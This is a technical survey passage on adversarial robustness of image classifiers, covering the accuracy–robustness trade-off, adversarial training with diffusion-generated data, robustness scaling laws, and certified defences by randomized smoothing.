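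They prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under this attack. Here δ is the clean error rate, not a perturbation.

The proof rests on the fact that attacked examples look exactly like ordinary examples of the other class. Let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is right, and e₂ its error rate on those whose strong feature is misleading. The clean error is

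p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂ ≤ δ.

Now attack an example whose strong feature is right. Its weak features point to the other class, so it looks like a clean example of that class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier gives the true label only when it would have erred on such a clean example, which happens at the rate e₂. By the same reasoning, it is right about an attacked example with a misleading strong feature at the rate e₁. Its accuracy under attack is therefore

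p·e₂ + (1 − p)·e₁.

Because p is at least 1/2, this is largest when all the clean errors fall on examples with a misleading strong feature. Then e₁ = 0 and e₂ = δ/(1 − p), which gives the bound.

In 10,000 examples with p = 0.95, the strong feature is misleading in 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 100 errors, and if all of them fall among those 500, its error rate there is 20%. The attack makes the other 9,500 examples resemble misleading examples from the opposite class, so the classifier gets only 20% of them right. That is 1,900 examples, or 19% of the total, and no classifier with 99% clean accuracy can do better. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

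More data would not help, since the bound applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. Adversarial training finds the robust solution in this case. For a linear classifier with weights w, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A positive weight wᵢ on a weak feature adds ηwᵢ to the average margin, but the attack subtracts εwᵢ. When ε is at least 2η, the loss exceeds the gain, so training sets these weights to zero.

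The weak features correspond to the predictive but fragile patterns that Ilyas and his co-authors later looked for in CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar in linear classifiers for MNIST digits. After ordinary training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the label, but after adversarial training it used only pixels whose correlation with the label was above a certain threshold.

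### Whether real image classes conflict in this way

Humans seem to recognise pictures both accurately and robustly, which suggests that image classification is unlike the constructed example. Tsipras and his co-authors reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect and robust classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from such patterns and would lose it under robust training.

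In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the trade-off is not inherent in real images. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. If this distance always exceeds 2ε, no perturbed image can lie within ε of two images with different labels. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image, while 2ε is about 0.062. In MNIST, the smallest distance was 0.737, which exceeds 2ε even at the usual ε of 0.3.

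They then prove that separation makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each input to the class containing the closest possible image. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. This classifier's scores also change slowly as the image changes, a property that some network designs try to enforce.

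The theorem assumes one knows every image a class could contain, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and his co-authors acknowledge this, and argue that images of different classes lying close together must be too rare to appear in the test sets. They also constructed neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets. This shows that a network can represent such a classifier, but not that training on the usual data would find it.

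The distances themselves are weak evidence. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, which is true of almost any two photographs. No classifier for the distribution of Tsipras and his co-authors is both 99% accurate and robust, yet samples from it would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two samples with opposite labels nearly always differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, far above the 0.12 the test requires.

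The distances that Yang and colleagues measured do rule out a simpler conflict between accuracy and robustness, in which neighbouring points have different labels. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which images are points on a line and the label alternates every ε. The best classifier for clean points has a natural error of zero but a robust error of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each.

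Their training experiments support their view better. Networks trained with standard adversarial training, TRADES or a related method were much more accurate on training images than on test images, both with and without an attack. Adding dropout, which switches off units at random during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and the related method and improved both clean and robust accuracy. The networks trained by these two methods without dropout had therefore not reached the limit of any unavoidable trade-off. But this does not show that perfect accuracy on both measures is possible.

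### The cost across published networks

Papers on robust networks rarely report the same network's accuracy without the defence. So Bunzel compared each RobustBench entry's clean accuracy with published figures for undefended networks in VanillaBench, which appeared in July 2026.

| CIFAR-10 budget | Mean clean accuracy of defended networks | Mean gap to the same or a similar architecture | Mean gap, exact matches only | Mean gap to the best undefended network |
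|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points | 12.01 points |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points | 7.71 points |

The comparison by architecture is the most useful for judging how much accuracy the defence loses, because the best undefended network may also have a better design. The comparison is imprecise, however, since 94 of the 184 matches across Bunzel's four benchmarks use a related network because nobody had published an undefended result for the exact one. For CIFAR-10, only 41 of 96 matches are exact under the ℓ∞ budget and 9 of 20 under the ℓ2 budget. WideResNet-70-16, for instance, is paired with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% undefended. If the larger network would do better than that without a defence, the pairing understates its loss.

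The average loss in clean accuracy is about the same with or without the approximate matches. For exact ℓ∞ matches it is 7.92 points, almost the same as the 7.9 that Mądry and his co-authors measured on their own wide ResNet. A network with 95% clean accuracy that loses this much makes between two and three times as many mistakes on ordinary images.

These figures come from the paper's tables, which some of its captions contradict. According to one caption, no defended CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy under the ℓ∞ budget, but the average is above 87%.

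The gap varies widely between networks, from 0.11 to 15.76 points under the ℓ∞ budget. One ℓ2 network is 0.40 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart, but that counterpart is only an approximate match. Among exact ℓ2 matches, the smallest gap is 0.84 points. The average clean accuracy of new ℓ∞ entries rose from 87.14% in 2018 to 91.42% in 2024, so part of the early loss of accuracy was avoidable. Better training on the same images does not explain all of that rise, since about a quarter of the ℓ∞ entries also used additional data.

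## What more data, larger networks and different layers add to adversarial training

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for adversarial training. During training, accuracy under attack on the test images rises and then falls, even though the training loss keeps dropping and clean accuracy stays steady. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this pattern, known as robust overfitting, in 2020. The network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on the training images, but the improvement no longer carries over to new images.

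One remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from before the decline. Most later work follows the 2023 training recipe of Wang, Pang and colleagues, who set aside 1,024 training images, ran 40-step PGD on them after every epoch and kept the version of the network that did best. Early stopping avoids the decline, but the network needs more images to keep improving.

### Generated images

The same recipe gets these images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, so it uses no new photographs. The model generates millions of labelled images, and the classifier trains with TRADES on a mixture of these and the originals.

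Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied only the mixture. They used ViT-B/2, a vision transformer with patches of 2 × 2 pixels, and could draw on 50 million generated images.

| Share of generated images in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
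| 40% | 93.00% | 70.01% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The PGD figures are probably two or three points too high, since the same design scored only about 71% under AutoAttack after twice as much training. But the trend is clear, and clean accuracy rises as much as robust accuracy. For this network, much of the drop in accuracy that seemed to come from adversarial training came from a shortage of data, which supports the view of Yang and his co-authors that the trade-off is not inherent in real images. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks, so the effect is larger here than it would be for a ResNet.

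The next table shows how much convolutional networks have improved. In a name such as WideResNet-28-10, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to an ordinary ResNet. An epoch means 50,000 images, regardless of source. The first row is standard adversarial training with no generated images, and all accuracies are for ℓ∞ 8/255.

| Network | Source of the result | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
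|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | Standard adversarial training | none | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
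| WideResNet-70-16 | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Doubling the training time on one million images added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy. Tripling it again with 20 million images added 3.4 points. The quality of the images also seems to matter. Wang and his co-authors used half as many images as Gowal's group, on the same network and for the same number of epochs, but a better diffusion model helped them reach 4.6 points higher robust accuracy.

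These pictures help even though the diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 images. This is probably because the classifier trains on each generated picture only once or a few times and so has little chance to memorise it. Generated pictures are also easier to classify than real ones, and networks trained on them need fewer internal dimensions to separate the classes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* mentions this as another possible reason they help, so realism may not be the main one.

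### A scaling law for robustness

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked how far this approach can go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings that differed in image quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst setting to 1.65 for the best.

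They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on the attacked test set. For a network with N weights trained on D images of FID F, and with their fitted constants, it is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where B = 9.89 × (1 + F)^−0.28 and E = 0.48 × (1 + F)^0.16.

The first term is the part of the loss due to the network's limited size, and halving it takes a network about 18 times as large. The second is the part due to limited data, and halving it takes about 20 times as many images. The last term, E, is the loss that remains however large the network or the dataset. Poorer images raise E and reduce B, so each additional image lowers the loss by less.

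A second fitted line converts the loss to accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

This is accuracy under 40-step PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which tends to be about a point higher than AutoAttack accuracy.

The paper's best network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. At an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to 0.695. The line then gives an accuracy of 73.6%. The measured AutoAttack accuracy was 73.71%, so the formula is accurate to within about a point here, even though this network was larger than any used for the fit.

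Most of that loss is the floor, which would remain at 0.561 even with an unlimited network and unlimited images of the same quality. Accuracy would then level off near 84%. The paper's headline limit of about 90% also requires an FID of zero, which lowers the floor to 0.48.

Getting close to that limit would take an enormous amount of computation. Bartoldson and his colleagues estimate the number of operations as 7,822 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of images, which gives about 1.4 × 10²¹ for their best network. They estimate that matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. By their formula, the best use of that much computation would be to train a network of nearly 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion images.

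The law was more useful at ordinary scales, where it implied that Wang's group had used too large a network on too few images. For the same amount of training computation, a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for their network of 267 million. Using a network half the optimal size adds only about 10% to the training computation, and the smaller network then needs less computation to run.

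### How far to trust the plateau

The formula predicted the loss well for two generator settings left out of the fit, which supports using it to choose a network and a dataset within or near the range tested. The 10³⁰ estimate, however, is about four billion times larger than the largest run in the fit.

The predicted limit also depends on the form of the curve. Bartoldson and colleagues tried a second formula that treats image quality differently and got a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the limit from 90% to 87%. A simple power law with no floor, fitted to a single generator, predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which corresponds to 88% on the accuracy line. For the same images, the two formulas with floors predict losses of 0.61 and 0.63, which correspond to 80% and 79%. The plateau is therefore partly an assumption, because fitting a curve with a constant term produces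 a limit.

The line that converts loss to accuracy also can't be right everywhere. It gives an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero, so it must bend somewhere. None of their networks came near a loss of 0.48, and no generator reached an FID of zero. The constants apply only to WideResNets trained in one way, and a better design or training method could change all of them.

Both exponents are small, so further gains from scale alone will require large increases in resources, even if the plateau turns out to be higher. This conclusion is safer than the estimate of the exact limit because the exponents rest on measurements over a wide range of sizes.

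### Attacked images that people misread

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, rating their confidence in each label as low or high. OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

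Average human accuracy was about 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit from the scaling law.

The team judged an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had changed the image to show a recognisable object of another class. For example, one perturbed horse looks like a dog. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

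The 90.46% figure for human accuracy reflects both errors caused by the attack and errors people would have made without it. It implies that people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, and so about 89% of the originals. They would therefore have mislabelled about 300 of the originals. The attack accounts for roughly 6.6 of the 9.5 percentage points of human error, which is close to the share of images judged invalid.

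Three labellers from the same research group are a small sample, and nobody tested people on the 7,371 images that the network got right. The close match with the scaling law may also be a coincidence, because the law predicts how a network performs against attacks made with its own gradients, whereas the people saw images made to fool a classifier. An attack that could target human vision directly would presumably fool people more often.

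Even so, the study shows that perturbations within a budget of 8/255 sometimes change what a picture depicts. This also weakens the argument that Yang and his co-authors base on distances between dataset images, because an image that people call a dog can lie within 8/255 of a horse, even though no CIFAR-10 horse lies within 16/255 of a CIFAR-10 dog.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving invalid images out of the benchmark. Their network then scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%. This correction can only raise the network's score, because they looked for invalid images only among its failures. Another network would fail on different images, so a fair ranking would need to test every network on the same set of images. Invalid images also affect training. They found that even ten-step PGD can make a training image ambiguous, and the network must then learn it under its old label.

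### Using the diffusion model's features

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) makes further use of the same generator. To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model has to build an internal description of what the picture contains. The paper adds a term to the training loss that falls as the classifier's internal description of an attacked image becomes more similar to the diffusion model's description of the unattacked one. A small extra network translates between the two descriptions. Only the classifier is kept after training, so the method adds no randomness that could mislead an attacker and no extra computation when the classifier is in use.

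| Network | Generated images | AutoAttack accuracy without the term | With the term | Gain in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 57.71% | 4.56 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% | 1.20 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% | 0.73 points |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% | 0.78 points |

The extra term raises robust accuracy most when training uses no generated images, and by about 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points when it does. The term and the generated images probably overlap in effect, since both pass on what the diffusion model has learned. But the gains vary little between repeated runs, and the term adds only about 4% to training time on CIFAR-10.

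The paper also tested replacing the diffusion model with a classifier trained on equally noisy images. With one million generated images, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without the extra term. The benefit therefore seems to depend on learning to generate images rather than on exposure to noise alone.

### Size, depth and width

A robust classifier needs more capacity than an ordinary one because it must predict the same class throughout a box around each image. Mądry and his co-authors saw this most clearly on MNIST, where PGD training made very small networks predict the same class for every digit, which did not happen with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, their wide ResNet was about two percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one under 20-step PGD.

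Larger networks still bring gains of about that size. Wu and colleagues list results for two networks that other groups trained on the same number of generated images for the same number of epochs. Moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, which has seven times as many weights, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 61.51% to 63.74% with one million images, and from 63.38% to 66.11% with 100 million.

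The arrangement of the layers matters less. In 2023 Peng, Xu and colleagues published design rules for robust convolutional networks, including a preferred range for the ratio of depth to width. A WideResNet-70-16 modified to follow these rules reached 71.07% under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the standard version trained on the same 50 million images. This gain is small and does not carry over to the ℓ2 norm. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports 68.71% for the modified network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, against 69.78% for the standard one.

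Many recent robust networks also replace the usual ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, with smooth ones such as SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number that rises gradually from 0 to 1. Smooth units should give PGD more useful gradients during training. All of Bartoldson's networks use SiLU, so the results do not show how much it contributes.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers had long trailed WideResNets on small datasets. Wu and colleagues argue that overfitting was the cause and that generated images remove it. They used Wang's recipe and the same 50 million images, with a few changes to the settings.

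| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The best transformer beats the WideResNet by 4.3 points of robust accuracy. After 2,000 epochs, the larger transformer leads by 1.5 points, and training it for 10,000 epochs adds the other 2.8. Bartoldson's WideResNet-94-16, which also trained for 10,000 epochs, scored 1.3 points less than the transformer despite having more weights and more and better training images. By either comparison, the transformer design adds between one and two points.

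Differences in training could explain part of even that lead. The transformers used the Lion optimiser because the usual one left ViT-B/2 with a clean accuracy of only 75%. Switching a WideResNet-28-10 to Lion raised its robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so the optimiser alone does not explain the lead. Using a TRADES weight of 3 instead of 5 improved ViT-B/2 by about 0.3 points.

The smaller transformer has a clearer practical advantage because it slightly outperforms a WideResNet with three times as many weights and needs 21.85 billion operations per image, compared with the WideResNet's 38.81 billion. Training the larger transformer still takes a lot of computation. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, its 10,000 epochs would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

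### Activation modules

Other researchers add small modules that rescale a network's internal signals. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, introduced one called A3. It learns a mask that divides the channels of a layer into two groups, and then computes

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁),

where s₁ is the total size of the activations in all channels and s₂ the total in the masked ones. A3 multiplies the masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, f is about 0.67, so the masked channels shrink to a third of their size and the others to two thirds.

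During training, the module also runs in reverse and enlarges the same signals by 1 + f and 2 − f. Two extra loss terms push the network to do better with the reduced signals than with the enlarged ones. The network uses only the reduced signals to make its final predictions.

On a ResNet-18 adversarially trained without generated images, the A3 module raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 58.66%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 44.28% to 47.28%. The wider gap between the two suggests that A3 makes PGD less effective as well as making the network more robust.

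An experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues supports this reading. They switched off the module in the trained network and changed nothing else.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Switching the module on adds 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the reliable gain comes from how A3 changes training, and remains when the module is off. Adding either of two older modules, CAS or CIFS, to the same network raised accuracy under 20-step PGD but lowered AutoAttack accuracy below that of adversarial training alone.

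### MeanSparse and the highest ℓ∞ score

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison also depends on a change to the activations. It is a WideResNet-94-16 that uses MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues, and it has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255. Its robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher than that of Bartoldson's network of the same design, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Wu's best transformer has 74.97% robust accuracy, too close to the MeanSparse network's for 10,000 test images to separate them reliably. The entries in the comparison, which date from 2018 to 2024, average 53.44% robust accuracy.

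MeanSparse changes a network after adversarial training. It measures the mean and spread of each channel's activations, then replaces values close to the mean with the mean. For example, if a channel has a mean of 0.5 and the method replaces everything within 0.1 of it, 0.45 and 0.58 both become 0.5, while 0.7 stays the same. This removes small variations around the mean, which carry little information about the class but which an attacker can add together.

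Inside the same band the gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, and the output jumps at the band's edges. Thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all networks had similar flat stretches and jumps, and their reported robustness collapsed under adaptive attacks. MeanSparse starts from a network that is already robust, so a comparable collapse is unlikely, but the extra 1.6 points could partly reflect a weaker attack. AutoAttack partly guards against this because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A stricter test would pass the gradient through the flat band unchanged and also try adversarial examples made on the original network without MeanSparse.

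## Gaussian smoothing and the guarantee it gives

The robust accuracies quoted for adversarial training are upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them. Randomized smoothing provides a lower bound on robust accuracy by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking a vote. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the perturbation that provably cannot change the answer.

### Blurring, noise training and randomized smoothing

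"Gaussian smoothing" refers to three methods. Blurring replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it before classification. Noise training adds random Gaussian noise to the training images, but the trained network then classifies images without added noise. Randomized smoothing, the only one of the three that comes with a certificate, classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added to each and returns the most common prediction.

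A blur removes fine, speckled perturbations, but it is a fixed linear operation, so a white-box attacker can treat it as the network's first layer and compute exact gradients through it. PGD then produces smoother perturbations. A change that raises a whole patch of pixels by 8/255 passes through a blur almost intact. A blur that weakened every perturbation tenfold would still leave the attacker with 0.8/255, which is enough to make an undefended network misclassify most images. Brau and colleagues note that stronger or better-tuned attacks have made input transformations in general less effective as defences.

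Noise training does no better on its own, since noise-trained networks had near-zero accuracy under PGD. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that several groups had nevertheless suggested noise training as a supplement to or replacement for adversarial training. The paper's own method uses a network's stability under noise to build a second classifier, and it is this second classifier that resists attacks.

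### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest.

Suppose that f gives class A to a share p of all noisy copies, with p above 1/2. Cohen and his co-authors prove that g then returns A for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

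R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9), for example, is about 1.28. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64. Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed the method earlier, using tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues had proved a larger radius, but both guarantees were smaller than they needed to be.

The proof starts with a fixed perturbation δ. Noisy copies of the original image form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and noisy copies of the perturbed image form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. The vote establishes only that the region where f outputs A contains a share p of the first cloud. Of all the regions that contain this share, the best for the attacker is the one that contains the least of the second cloud.

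To build that region, one should fill it with points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

exp(δ·z/σ² + constant),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst region therefore takes in all the points furthest back against δ until it holds a share p of the first cloud. Its edge is a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Any curve in the boundary would exchange some of these points for others that are more common in the second cloud, and so leave class A with more votes after the attack.

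With the flat boundary, only the position along δ matters. The boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x, since a share p of the first cloud falls short of it. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, so the share of votes for A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This lower bound stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce the share to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.5 to 61%.

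A later result, which Cohen and colleagues credit to two other groups, gives the same radius in a different way. The noise limits how fast the vote can change, whatever the base classifier does. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, and the answer is safe until Φ⁻¹(p) falls to zero.

The proof holds for any base classifier f, including a network of any size or design. Without further information about f, no larger radius can be guaranteed, because for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote would give a smoothed classifier whose answer the perturbation changes. For a linear two-class classifier, smoothing changes no answers, and R is exactly the distance to the decision boundary.

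For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Take images with a single pixel, noise with σ = 1, and a base classifier that outputs B within 0.61 of zero and A everywhere else. At zero, the base classifier outputs A for 54% of noisy samples, so the certified radius is only 0.10. But that percentage is higher at every other point, so no perturbation of any size changes the smoothed classifier's output.

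### Sampling, bounding and abstaining

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions.
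4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses new copies because the class that led in the first sample may have led partly by chance.

If the candidate wins 90,000 of the 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, almost the same as the 0.64 it would be if p were known to be 0.9. If the candidate wins 90 of 100 votes, the bound drops to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.38.

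Sampling limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on the winning class's probability is 0.001^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 votes. The radius is then 3.81σ, or about 1.9 at σ = 0.5, even if the base classifier gives the same answer for every possible image. Taking a hundred times as many samples would raise this limit only to about 2.4.

The confidence level applies to each image separately, so the procedure may return an invalid radius for up to one image in a thousand on average. Cohen and colleagues derived a corrected lower bound for the whole test set and found it hardly differed from the uncorrected figure.

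Classifying an image without certifying it takes far fewer samples. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy, with abstentions on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies the abstentions fell to 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention, because a perturbation slightly shorter than R may bring the vote close to a tie, and the procedure will then often decline to answer. Apart from the small chance of a sampling error, the certificate rules out a wrong answer within the radius, but not an abstention.

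### Training the base classifier

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of σ√d, or about 28, while the radius in the example is 0.64. Clean training images contain nothing like this much noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when the base classifier has not been trained with noise, although the theorem still holds.

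Noise training therefore matters here, even though it is useless as a defence on its own. Cohen and colleagues train with the usual cross-entropy loss on noisy images. They justify this by showing that the average loss over noisy copies is at least −log of the average probability of the correct class, so lowering the loss pushes that probability up. The average probability is a smooth approximation to the share of votes for the correct class. Training worked best with the same σ as in the vote, and too little noise did more harm than too much.

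### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate 110-layer ResNet as the base classifier for each σ and ran certification on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The columns from 0.25 to 1.5 give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius, and the last column is calculated from the limit of 3.81σ.

| σ | Clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Largest possible radius |
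|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% | 1.9 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% | 3.8 |

For a given vote, the radius grows in proportion to σ, but more noise also obscures the image, so the votes are closer and more of them are wrong. Raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 extends the certificates to radii above 1 but lowers clean accuracy by 36 points.

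The σ with the highest figure in a column is not always the best choice, because its clean accuracy may be much lower. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, σ = 0.50 certifies 43% of the images and σ = 0.25 certifies 42%, but the σ = 0.25 network has 11 points more clean accuracy. At a radius of 1.0, σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00 both certify 22%, but their clean accuracies differ by 19 points. Some of the zeros in the table are due to the limited number of samples. With σ = 0.25, for instance, 100,000 samples can never certify a radius of 1.0, however robust the classifier is.

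Smoothing also scales to large photographs, which other certified defences could not yet handle in 2019. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and certified 49% of the images they tested at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. On CIFAR-10, they compared smoothing with an earlier method by Wong and colleagues, whose certificates hold with certainty. Smoothing the same small ResNet architecture certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and smoothing a larger classifier did better at every radius.

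### Running PGD against a vote

A tiny change to an image almost never changes the base classifier's answer for any one noisy copy, so the vote count gives PGD no slope to follow. The attacker can instead raise the average loss over the noise,

average over η of L(x + δ + η, y), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r.

Cohen and colleagues sum the gradients from several noisy copies of the image before each ℓ2 step of PGD. This is expectation over transformation applied to Gaussian noise. With 100 noisy copies per step, a 20-step attack takes 2,000 gradient computations, and the attacker must then take a vote over new noisy copies to check whether the attack worked.

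If an image has a valid certificate, this attack cannot succeed within the certified radius. A success there would suggest a rare sampling error or a bug. Beyond the radius, a successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness, and the gap between that bound and the certified radius is the most by which the certificate could underestimate robustness. Gradient masking can inflate the upper bound but not the certificate, which depends only on the classifier's votes on noisy copies of the image.

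*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* adapts PGD to the smoothed classifier and trains the base classifier on the perturbed images it produces. The resulting networks consistently had higher certified accuracy than all earlier provably ℓ2-robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by what the paper calls a significant margin. PGD improves training, but the proof does not depend on it, so a weak attack during training would lower certified accuracy but would not make it misleading.

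### Removing the noise before classification

The base classifier can also be a denoiser followed by an ordinary network. The theorem still applies, because it holds for any f. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this approach, placing a custom-trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, which needs no retraining. When the denoiser was trained with access to the classifier's gradients, the results were almost as good as those of Cohen and his co-authors. Without that access they were worse, but the method could still certify commercial image-recognition services available only through an API.

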